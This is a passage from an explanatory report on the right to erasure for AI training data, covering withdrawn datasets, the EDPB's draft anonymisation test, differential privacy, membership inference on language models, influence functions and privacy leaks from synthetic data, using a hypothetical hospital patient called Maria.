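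These duties are hard to carry out for a dataset like CommonPool. Users had downloaded it and its companion datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit. Common Crawl publishes the legal opt-out requests it receives, so that users of its archive can see which material the owners want excluded. This works well enough for newspapers, which do not mind having their web addresses listed, but a public list of pages that private individuals want forgotten would help people find embarrassing material about them.

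LAION found a way around this when it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new table and delete the rows that are not in the new one. LAION had also removed tens of millions of harmless or merely explicit links, so the comparison does not reveal which few thousand were illegal. A dataset maker could handle erasure requests the same way by deleting a random selection of other rows at the same time. It would lose some data, but very little in a dataset of billions.

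### Withdrawn datasets and models in the dark

Withdrawing a whole dataset doesn't necessarily end its use. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of these, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had been withdrawn in 2019 after criticism. They found that researchers went on using both through copies that others had kept and derived datasets under other names.

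The study predates today's image generators, but the same thing happened with LAION-5B. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Yet an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had singled out as popular for generating explicit images, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for more than eight months. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway took it down only the week LAION released the cleaned dataset. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, as its makers acknowledge. They built it separately from the same crawls, so a picture that LAION removes can remain in CommonPool, and its makers may never hear of the removal request.

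A developer trains a model on Maria's post and releases it. Someone adapts it for customer service, and someone else merges that version with a third model. Each new model may contain personal data from the first, but the people who built it may not know where the data came from, and Maria does not know that the new models exist. Grasshoff and colleagues call these untraceable later models "models in the dark". If Maria asks either the first or the last developer to erase her data, the other models in the chain stay as they are.

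The first developer's duties depend on how it distributes its model. If it only runs the model as a service, it has one copy to correct. If it gave the model to a few customers, Article 19 applies, and the CNIL expects it to send them the corrected version. If it published the model, it has only the vaguer duty in Article 17(2), and telling everyone who has a copy is close to impossible. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, more than a billion times. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as with ordinary software, but nobody can force people to install the updates, and the files are many gigabytes in size. Even an installed update may not help, because it does not correct models already derived from the old version.

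### Gates, logs and licences

Dataset makers could at least keep track of who gets the dataset directly from them. The CNIL recommends recording who downloads a dataset or, in the riskiest cases, providing access through a programming interface. It also advises makers to announce new versions and to require in the licence that users apply later deletions to their own copies.

An interface is the strongest of these measures if users read the data through it each time they need it, because a deletion then takes effect for everyone at once. But a developer that trains on billions of items will want its own copy, so a gated download is more realistic. LAION requires people to share their contact details before they can download a version of Re-LAION-5B, so it knows whom to notify. The download page showed 4,269 downloads in one month, which would make a separate message about every erasure impractical,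 but LAION could manage a monthly list of deleted rows.

The page also lists models trained on the dataset. Erasure would need a list like this, but its accuracy depends on what developers enter. Several of the models date from October 2023, ten months before Re-LAION-5B came out, so their developers must have used the earlier version.

Hosting services can also undermine deletions. In a complaint on Hugging Face titled *Legal issue(s)*, a user alleged that nobody had processed any erasure requests for LAION's datasets there in over a year. The user also objected that the site keeps the history of each dataset. If it does, anyone can still find a deleted row by opening an earlier version, unless the dataset's maker deletes the history too.

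Licence terms bind people who agree to them, and a dataset's maker can sue if it finds a violation. It will rarely find one, because companies seldom disclose their training data. Many public datasets also lack suitable terms. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research, yet released the table under a standard licence that allows commercial use and does not require users to apply later deletions.

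These measures work much better for the hospital's table than for a public web dataset. The hospital can give the table to a handful of named recipients, forbid them to pass it on, and require written confirmation that they have deleted Maria's row. For a public dataset, access gates and logs reach people who would probably have complied anyway. They are still useful because developers who want to comply currently have no reliable way to learn what to delete.

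### What deletions do to the dataset

Losing a few records hardly affects a large dataset. The 2,236 links that LAION removed after matching hashes were 0.000038% of the total. Its research version has 65 million (1.1%) fewer rows than the original, and a stricter version has 176 million (3%) fewer, mainly because LAION also filtered out explicit material. LAION considers even these larger cuts insignificant for the dataset's scale. CommonPool's makers tested a related measure, blurring faces, and found that models trained on images with and without it performed similarly on their benchmarks, though this would not be true of a system meant to recognise faces.

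Size matters less than who leaves. If a share p of the people leave, the average of any measurement changes by

p × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 patients stay 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days, and 300 of them withdraw. If the 300 are a random selection, the average typically changes by about a hundredth of a day. But if they were seriously ill and had stayed 15 days on average, the average for the remaining patients is 4.69 days, and a model trained on their records will predict stays that are too short. Collecting more patients' records does not help if the seriously ill keep withdrawing at the same rate.

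Such differences are likely because an objection needs personal reasons, so those who succeed will more often be people with an illness, a stalker or an embarrassing past. Direct evidence from erasure requests is scarce, but CommonPool's dead links give some idea of what happens when many items disappear. Hong and colleagues found that the missing images were on average larger than those still available, contained more faces and matched their captions better. Links whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers were dead slightly more often than average, while those whose captions mentioned résumés were dead considerably less often. The differences were mostly small, but with a fifth of the images gone, even a small difference changes the dataset more than a large one would after a few hundred erasure requests.

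Deletions affect results for small groups most. If the hospital has 12 patients with a rare disease and six leave the dataset, the uncertainty of any average for that disease grows by about 40%, even if the six were typical. The hospital can correct some of the bias by giving more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left. To do this, it needs to know how many patients of each kind it had at the start, but a count of one or two may be enough to identify someone. The hospital also can't make this correction for a certain kind of patient if all of them have left.

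## Measuring one person's influence on what is made from a dataset

After the hospital deletes Maria's row, it still has the statistics, synthetic table and prediction models it made while the row was there. Whether she can ask for anything more depends on how much these still reveal about her. One way to find out is to compare each with what the hospital would have produced without her data.

### The with-and-without comparison

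D is the original dataset, and D′ is the same dataset without Maria's records. A is whatever the hospital does with the data, such as calculating an average or training a model. A(D) is what the hospital produced, A(D′) is what it would have produced without her records, and the difference between them is her influence.

The same row can have almost no influence on one product and a large influence on another. For the average length of stay, A(D) is 5 days and A(D′) is 4.9996 days, a difference too small to notice. But suppose the hospital also publishes averages by disease, and only Maria and a patient called Paul have her disease. She stayed nine days and he stayed 11, so the average for that disease is 10 days with her row and 11 without it.

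Because training a model is partly random, comparing one model trained with Maria's row to one trained without it proves little. The hospital would have to train several of each and check whether the two groups differ from each other more than the models within each group do.

The comparison also depends on which records count as Maria's. If D′ leaves out her own forum post but keeps the neighbour's post about "the woman at number 12", a model trained on D′ can still learn something about her. Most experiments remove a single row or document, so they understate the influence of someone who appears in many.

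### The EDPB's draft test for anonymous data

European regulators adopted the same comparison in July 2026, in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which explain how to tell whether data is anonymous. The consultation was open until 30 October, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, and the final version will replace advice from 2014.

The draft has three criteria:

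- No record isolation: the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset.
- No inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

A controller can treat data that meets all three as anonymous. If the data fails any of them, the controller has to examine whether someone could actually use the weakness to identify a person.

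The third criterion matters most for models and many statistics, which have no rows to isolate. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights and interests and it relies on the data in question rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone reads that green is a popular colour and concludes that Connor likes green. The conclusion is personal data about Connor, but the statement that green is popular is not, because it would be just as true without him.

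Paragraph 71 gives controllers three ways to check whether a conclusion relies on someone's records. Ideally, they trace how the conclusion came about. If the process is too opaque, they can produce a second version of the data from a dataset that excludes the person and see whether the conclusion still follows. If the original dataset no longer exists, they can try to show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge. Footnote 43 illustrates the second method with a fictional John Smith. D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without his records, and A(D) and A(D′) are the data produced from each. If an inference about him works the same way from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from the population and not from his data.

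Suppose the hospital's model predicts that a 40-year-old with Maria's disease will stay nine days. The hospital retrains the model without Maria's row and runs the same prediction again. If the result is still nine days, the model has learned something general about such patients, but if it drops to five, the first prediction depended on her data.

Only the hospital can run this test, because nobody else has D, so Maria has to trust the result. The footnote gives no threshold for how different the two answers may be. The test also covers only one person at a time, which is feasible for a small model but takes far too much computation for a large language model.

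The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. But an inference violates the third criterion only if the attacker has good reason to believe it. In another example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. This does not violate the criterion.

### Anonymous for whom

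The draft follows EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling that the status of coded data can depend on who holds it, but sets limits on this principle. If the hospital gives coded records to an independent research institute, their status depends on whether the institute itself can identify patients. The institute still cannot treat the records as anonymous if it is likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients. If the hospital hires a company to analyse the records on its behalf, they remain personal data for the company too, even if the company cannot identify anyone.

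Maria may therefore have a right to erasure against the hospital but not against the institute that holds a copy of its table. The hospital's own duties still apply. The court held that the SRB, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had to tell people about a recipient even if the data was anonymous for that recipient, because this duty depends on whether the data was personal for the SRB when the SRB collected it. By the same logic, the hospital should probably notify the institute when it erases Maria's row, although the court did not rule on that duty.

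*Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, supports the relative view but calls the draft "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". The draft gives a hospital the right questions for checking whether its table is anonymous, but little help in choosing a technique or deciding when the remaining risk is small enough.

### Differential privacy

Four computer scientists proposed a much stricter version of the comparison in 2006. A procedure A has differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's records, and every set S of possible results,

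Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

Pr means probability, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person was in the data. This limit covers every possible dataset and everyone in it, whereas the EDPB's comparison concerns one dataset and one person.

A procedure can meet this limit only if it is partly random. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of its patients with Maria's disease, which is two with her and one without her. It adds to the count a random number, usually between −3 and 3, from a distribution whose density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each unit of distance from zero. A published result of 2.4 is about 2.7 times as likely with Maria in the data as without her. No result has a higher ratio, so ε is 1 and δ is 0.

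Now suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria was in the data. With δ = 0, the result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, which is a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981:1, or about 99.97%. The limit also depends on what the observer believed before:

| ε | Highest belief from a prior of 1% | Highest belief from a prior of 50% |
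|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve far less. But at ε = 8, a controller can hardly show from the formula alone that the risk is "insignificant", as the EDPB requires, and would need other evidence.

The term δ allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. It has to be very small, because a program that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes their entire record satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, even though it exposes one patient every time it runs.

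A guarantee that protects single records is weaker for a person who has several. With k records, ε becomes kε. If Maria visited the hospital eight times and each visit has its own row, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row becomes ε = 8 for her, and the highest belief rises from 73% to 99.97%. δ grows even faster, here by a factor of about 1,700. The hospital can avoid this by grouping rows by patient and limiting each patient's total influence. A company with a web crawl usually can't, because it doesn't know which pages are about the same person.

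Organisations that advertise differential privacy need to state what counts as one person's data, as well as ε and δ. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official US guidance on assessing such claims. A developer has to build the guarantee in before training. If a model was trained without it, people can only estimate how much someone's records influenced the model.

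### Guessing who was in the data

Membership inference is a test that estimates whether a record was in the data. The EDPB lists it among the inferences that can make data personal, since membership alone may reveal something about the person. If the hospital's table covers only cancer patients, anyone who learns that Maria is in it also learns that she had cancer.

Most tests of whether a language model was trained on a text use the probability the model assigns to that text, because training usually raises it. But a model also assigns a high probability to common phrases, even in a text it wasn't trained on. Stronger tests therefore use reference models. LiRA, one of the strongest, trains many models with the text and many without it, then infers whether the text was in the examined model's training data by checking which group that model resembles more.

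Researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained thousands of reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run the LiRA attack at a realistic scale. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

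*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a true with-and-without comparison for a published model. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. The researchers repeated a stage of the 1-billion-parameter version's training that covered 50 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The released model served as the version trained without any of these documents.

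In the 4,832 pairs whose inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, training on that document raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The effect was clear across the group but was rarely enough to identify a single document. With the released model as a reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the test identified 3.8% of the inserted ones.

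Short posts were easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection was also easier when the data contained copies of a text. With eight copies of a paper, the detection rate was 79%, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Maria's forum post is short and other sites may have copied it, so the low overall figure probably understates her risk.

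Several documents by the same person would also make detection easier. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the documents had been in the training data. But this required a reference model that was almost identical but trained without the documents, which outsiders would not normally have. With an earlier public version of OLMo 2 as the reference, it took 87 pairs.

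A high score for Maria's post can also be misleading, because the model may only have been trained on many similar posts. Scientific papers that the researchers had not inserted also became more probable because the model had been trained on similar ones, and this increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. In *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 18 tests reached an average AUC of 0.68 on carefully matched texts. When the texts from inside and outside the training data differed in other ways, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

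Small specialised datasets carry more risk. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports results for a 600-million-parameter language model further trained on clinical notes. The best of five tests reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the random starting point.

### Why a weak average does not clear an individual

Suppose a test recognises ten of the hospital's 10,000 patients with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

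0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

The ten patients are completely exposed, even though this result looks like pure guessing. They are likely to be unusual cases, such as people with rare diseases. Under the EDPB's draft, the table is personal data if an attacker can confidently identify even one patient. A hospital that reports only an average therefore has not shown that its data is anonymous.

A test may also fail to detect a trace that documents left in a model because the test is weak. Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 on a set of OLMo 2 documents, while simple tests without a reference model scored around 0.52 on the same documents, barely better than chance.

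Results for individuals are also unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that for many texts, the test's result could reverse depending on the random order of training. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), repeated runs of the same attack flagged different people. Combining the runs identified more of the people who were in the data, but also produced more false alarms.

Evidence that a model learned from Maria's post does not show that the model will repeat it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of them with a realistic number of attempts.

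### Influence functions

A company that has both the model and its training data can ask how the model's answer to a particular question would change without Maria's post. Influence functions estimate this without retraining:

change in error on q ≈ (1/n) × slope(q) × H⁻¹ × slope(z)

Here z is Maria's record, q is the question with its answer, and n is the number of training examples. The slopes are the kind gradient descent uses, and H describes how quickly they change. The estimate is large if z and q depend on the same parameters in a similar way.

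The hospital's average, for example, can be treated as a model with one parameter, currently 5, whose error for each patient is half the squared difference between the parameter and the patient's actual stay. Maria stayed nine days, so the slope of her error is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. Removing her should change the parameter by about −4 / 10,000, or −0.0004, which is almost identical to the exact result.

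The method is much less reliable for large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that the method approximates retraining if the error has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Neither is normally true of a language model. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the usual mathematical corrections change what the method estimates, so the result may no longer be the effect of leaving a record out.

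Checking the estimates takes a lot of retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the true effect of removing just 50 examples from a dataset of 1,024 short texts. Repeating the experiment with 50 random starting points to average out chance brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Influence functions can help a company find the records that probably matter most for an answer, but a low estimate is weak evidence that Maria's post had no effect.

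Influence functions also predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each record. But the effect of removing several people's records together often differs from the sum of their individual effects, even in a simple table. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), influence functions are also comparatively inaccurate for models with very many parameters.

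### How removing one person can expose another

Paul, the other patient with Maria's disease, now asks the hospital to erase his data. The published table had shown two patients with an average stay of 10 days. After the erasure, the new table shows one patient who stayed nine days, which reveals Maria's exact stay. Anyone who kept the old table can also calculate that Paul stayed 2 × 10 − 9 = 11 days.

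The same can happen in trained models. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. The researchers trained 200,000 models on random parts of the collection and used LiRA to find the 5,000 images that were easiest to detect, which were mostly unusual or mislabelled. They then removed these images and repeated the experiment.

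At a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 images, the test had originally caught 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were to remain. The researchers therefore expected it to catch 0.1% after the removal, but it caught 0.6%. Once the most unusual images were gone, others that had been relatively safe became easier to detect. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the overall rate.

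The effect was local, and removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the test's success rate on one other picture from 66% to 81%. Someone who controls several records could therefore request their erasure to expose another person. Such exposure would more often be accidental, because the people most at risk are also the most likely to ask for erasure.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They inserted real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. They then entered 25,000 prompts and collected the addresses the model produced.

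Next they removed those addresses from the data, repeated the further training from the original model and entered the same prompts. The new model produced other addresses from the dataset, and new ones stopped appearing only after four rounds of removal. Chance differences between training runs did not explain the new addresses, since models retrained after a removal produced more of them than models retrained on the full data. The original model had already assigned higher probabilities to the newly exposed addresses than to those that never appeared, so they had probably been close to memorisation from the start.

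Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. This differs from the CIFAR-10 result, but the two studies used different measures. Carlini and colleagues measured the overall detection rate, which can stay the same while some people's risk rises and others' falls. Borkar and colleagues counted newly exposed addresses, using models further trained on a small dataset. Neither study shows how often removing a few people from a web-scale dataset exposes others.

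Adding data can be just as risky. The researchers also trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. The model trained on all of them revealed up to about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. Adding strangers with similar names or addresses to the dataset can therefore raise Maria's risk.

Differential privacy limits this problem because its guarantee holds for every possible dataset, including the one left after other people's erasure requests. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer who sees only the new model can go from 50% to at most 73% belief about Maria, whoever else has left the dataset. If the observer also has the old model, the two values of ε add up to 2, and the limit rises to 88%.

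Without such a guarantee, a controller has to repeat its tests after each substantial round of deletions. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment, mainly because techniques for identifying people improve and more data about them becomes available, but the onion effect is another reason. Article 17 has no exception for erasure that exposes someone else, so the hospital can't protect Maria by refusing Paul's request, but it can merge the averages for rare diseases into a larger group before it publishes the new table.

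## Synthetic data made from personal records

A hospital may train a generator on patients' records and give a software firm the synthetic records it produces instead of the real ones. Whether a patient's right to erasure extends to the synthetic records depends on how much information from that patient's record the generator reproduced in them.

### How a generator passes on a row

The simplest generator counts how often each value occurs in each column, then draws every column separately. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients are 40 years old, 300 stayed nine days, and only Maria and Paul have her disease. A synthetic table of the same size will contain the disease about twice. But a row with all three of Maria's values has a probability of

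0.01 × 0.03 × 0.0002 = 0.00000006

and will almost never appear. The price is that the generator ignores how the columns are related, so it gives children the diseases of old age.

A Bayesian network draws the columns in order, and each can depend on earlier ones. It might draw an age, then a disease from those that patients of this age had, then a length of stay from patients with the same age and disease. If Paul is 62, Maria is the only 40-year-old with her disease. The network draws the age of 40 with a probability of 1% and then her disease with a probability of 1%. It then always draws her stay of nine days, because it has no other example. Her combination now has a probability of 0.01%, and a table of 10,000 rows has a 63% chance of containing it. If the hospital had left her record out of the original data, the probability would be zero. The row has no name, but someone who knows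 that Maria is 40 and was a patient there may guess her diagnosis from it.

Newer generators are neural networks. CTGAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the developer has added to real examples, and can then turn pure noise into a new example. Both methods also work for images. For text, developers usually train an existing language model further on private documents, then prompt it to generate new ones of a certain kind.

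According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026), early products, from about 2018 to 2022, produced one synthetic table and then discarded the generator. Many current products let customers query the generator itself, for as many tables as they like or for rows of a chosen type. A customer could ask the hospital's generator for 1,000 patients with Maria's disease, and all 1,000 records would be variations on the records of two people.

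### Tests on tables

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the dataset no longer contains the original records. Experiments do not support this claim for people whose records are unusual.

In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested whether an attack program could tell from synthetic data if a particular person's record had been in the original data. They drew 1,000 records from a Texas hospital dataset or from Adult, a sample of the 1994 US census, and either included the target record or left it out. They then fitted a generator to these records and produced 1,000 synthetic rows. The attack program was trained on synthetic tables made from other samples. For each dataset, the researchers tested five random records and five outliers, such as patients with very high charges.

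They scored the protection from 0 to 1, where 0 means the attacker does as well as with the real table and 1 means the synthetic table gives the attacker no advantage. The random records scored close to 1. With one version of the attack, four of the five hospital outliers averaged below 0.8 under all three ordinary generators, and one scored below 0.005 with CTGAN. Which outliers were exposed depended on the generator and on what the attacker looked at. Even the generator that draws each column separately gave one census record a score below 0.32, so the reassuring calculation for Maria above is not a guarantee.

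*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a leak can arise. The record that was easiest to detect in its tests of older generators belonged to the only person in the Adult dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN had trained on the record, and in none when it had not. A single synthetic row with that country therefore reveals that the person's record was in the training data.

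People whose records are not outliers can also be at risk. For one combination of generator and dataset, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Many of the vulnerable records were not among the 100 that a standard method had selected as most exposed. A hospital that removes its most unusual patient records before fitting a generator would probably miss some of the patients who need protection.

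### Why distance is a poor test

Attacks of this kind take a lot of computing, since the tester has to fit hundreds or thousands of generators. Many developers instead measure how close the synthetic rows are to the real ones. They find the nearest real training row for each synthetic row, do the same for a set of real rows that they kept out of training, and compare the two lists of distances. The table passes if

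5th percentile (synthetic to training) ≥ 5th percentile (held-out to training)

Under this measure, the synthetic rows must be no closer to the training data than other people's real rows are. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely only on distance measures like this one, and that the European Commission used such measures to assess synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

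Yao and colleagues produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables using three older generators and three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every table passed this test and two related ones, yet the attack detected some records with an AUC above 0.8. In the combination with the most failures, 12% of the tables failed, but the attack worked as well on the tables that passed as on those that failed. Tables from two diffusion models also passed, but attackers with access to the model could identify more than 20% of the training records they tested without a false alarm. This was true for all ten tables from one diffusion model and more than half of the ten from the other.

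The test counts all columns equally, but a leak may be in only one of them. The synthetic rows with "Holland-Netherlands" were not the closest to the real person's record. Similarly, a synthetic patient with Maria's disease but a different age, postcode and treatment is far from her row by this measure.

Taking a percentile also hides the worst cases. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a small example in which the synthetic data consisted of three slightly altered copies of real outliers and 70 copies of a harmless average point. The data passed because the 5th percentile misses the three copies, which make up only 4.1% of the rows. In another example, the synthetic data was an exact copy of the held-out records and also passed, although publishing it would expose everyone in that half of the data. The scores can themselves leak information, because they are computed from the real records. Attackers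 who could repeatedly request rows from a generator and see the scores have reconstructed whole training records.

Exact matches are no better as evidence. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that a match does not prove memorisation, because different people may share the same values, and that the absence of matches does not prove privacy. A synthetic record of an 80-year-old with a broken hip will match a real patient in most hospitals. Maria's combination of values is different because it would not have appeared without her.

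### Faces and text

In pictures, too, resemblance is uncertain evidence that a particular person's data was used. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) reports finding images that resembled the generators' training photographs in all six synthetic face datasets examined. But strangers can look alike, and Borsukiewicz (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed that earlier tests also reported leaks from real datasets that the generator had never used. A new measure meant to correct this still found leakage in three synthetic datasets, CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet. Most synthetic images drew on several people rather than one. Someone who finds a synthetic face that looks like theirs therefore has reason to ask whether their photograph was used, but not proof that it was.

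Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo*. They further trained the language model Mistral-7B on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles, then prompted it for new texts with the same labels, such as positive reviews. They either put each test passage, called a canary, into the training data 12 times or left it out. To infer whether a canary had been included, an attacker who saw only the synthetic text used it to build a simple model of which words follow each other, and checked whether that model gave the canary a higher probability than usual.

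For canaries that resembled the other texts, this attack reached an AUC of 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news. An attacker who could query the language model reached 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. A patient with a single letter in a hospital's files is thus much safer if the hospital releases only synthetic letters, although someone with many similar letters may not be.

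The synthetic text revealed its training data mainly through small changes in how often words occurred together, which no search for Maria's sentences would find. Copying played a smaller part. In one experiment, about five of the 47 four-word runs in a canary (a passage written to test for leaks) appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and about four when it was not. Very odd passages also behaved differently from odd table rows. They were the easiest to detect in the model itself, but the model hardly ever drew on them when it wrote ordinary reviews, so the attack on the synthetic text did no better than guessing. This protection may disappear if someone prompts the generator for odd passages.

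### Generators with differential privacy

A hospital can limit each patient's influence on the generator by adding noise while fitting it. If the generator is based on counts, the hospital adds noise to the counts before drawing any rows. If it is a neural network, the hospital usually caps how far one record can move the parameters in each training step and adds noise to the combined change. Both methods limit each patient's influence on the parameters, so the limit holds even if someone can inspect the generator.

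The guarantee also covers everything that people later make from the generator without going back to the real data. The hospital can generate a thousand synthetic tables, and the firm can train its program on all of them, without weakening the guarantee. If the hospital adjusts the generator on real records again, it uses up more of the limit. A row identical to Maria's may still appear, but with a small ε, an observer cannot tell whether it came from her record or from the noise.

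The added noise reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose the hospital uses the generator that draws columns separately, has 15 columns and wants a total ε of 1. If it divides this equally, the counts in each column get an ε of 1/15, and the noise in each count is typically about 15. For a common disease with 2,000 patients, this is an error of 0.75%. For Maria's disease, with two patients, the noisy count might be 17, or a negative number that the program sets to zero. The synthetic table would then show either far too many patients with the disease or none, so it would be of little use to a doctor looking for treatments for rare diseases.

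Ganev and De Cristofaro cite the US census, where differential privacy disproportionately distorted the counts of small and minority communities and raised fears of unfair funding. This is hard to avoid, since the people whose records stand out most need the most noise to hide them. For larger groups, the loss can be modest. Stadler and colleagues trained a program to predict a hospital patient's risk of death in five categories. With 1,000 patients, it was right 72.2% of the time after training on real data, 68.0% after training on ordinary synthetic data and 62.0% after training on synthetic data with differential privacy at ε = 10. With 5,000 patients, accuracy was 68.9% with ordinary synthetic data, and adding differential privacy lowered it by only 0.5 percentage points, to 68.4%.

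The guarantee holds only if the program implements it correctly. Stadler and colleagues also tested two differentially private generators at ε = 0.1, where protection scores should in theory have been above 0.89. Two of the five hospital outliers scored below 0.1. Both programs had read the list of categories and the range of each number directly from the real table, without protecting them with noise. If Maria were the only patient with her disease, its name in the list would be enough to reveal that she was in the data.

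The researchers fixed this by supplying the categories and ranges from elsewhere. Most outliers then got the promised protection, but the synthetic data became much less useful. One type of charge averaged between 9,000 and 11,000 in the real data. At ε = 10, the synthetic average was off by 34,000 when the program read the ranges from the real table, and by 621,000 when the ranges came from elsewhere.

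There is no agreed safe value of ε, and Ganev and De Cristofaro put most real deployments between 1 and 20. At the upper end, controllers have to rely on attacks to show that the data is safe. *Aim High, Stay Private*, a 2025 paper on synthetic behavioural health data, reports no meaningful risk at ε = 10, but it tested only eight records, with an attack based on the closest distance. *CoRTeC*, a November 2026 paper on a newer method, states the general limitation that attacks "bound leakage only as far as they are strong".

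### When the synthetic table is anonymous

According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, some legal scholars want to treat synthetic data as anonymous in general, while others say that it can be personal, pseudonymous or anonymous depending on how identifiable people are. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation support the second view. They treat synthetic data and AI models as data that represents correlations in the original information. If someone can query such data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person, it fails the third of the EDPB's criteria.

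If the hospital's table passes all three, the GDPR does not apply to it. Maria can't have it erased or regenerated, even though her row helped to produce it. The hospital can keep using it after she withdraws her consent. If someone later finds an attack that works on the table, it would be personal data again and she could make a new request.

After a hospital makes an anonymous synthetic table, a patient's original row is still personal data, and Article 17 applies to it as before. Anonymisation can replace erasure only if the hospital also gets rid of the row and every copy that still identifies her. The EDPB uses the term "anonymisation" whether or not the controller deletes the original data, and it expressly gives no guidance on laws that may require erasure.

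### When the table still reveals something about her

If one patient is identifiable in a synthetic table, the GDPR applies to the whole table unless the hospital handles the parts separately. But Article 17 entitles people only to the erasure of data about themselves, so if the table exposes only one patient, Paul, another patient, Maria, seems to have nothing in it to erase. The hospital therefore has to compare the results with and without Maria's own record.

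If the comparison shows that the table reveals her diagnosis, the right to erasure applies to the table. Deleting the synthetic row that matches hers may not be enough. The attacks by Stadler and colleagues used averages, frequencies and correlations across the whole table, and deleting one row does not remove that kind of leak. The hospital can address both the matching row and the wider leak by refitting the generator without her record and generating a new table.

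Drawing a new table from the old generator would not satisfy her request. In the Bayesian network example, each new table has a 63% chance of containing her combination, and "Holland-Netherlands" kept reappearing in the same way.

The hospital also has to delete the old table and tell the firm to do the same, because comparing the two versions could expose her. It should repeat its tests for the remaining patients before releasing the new table.

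### When the hospital keeps the generator

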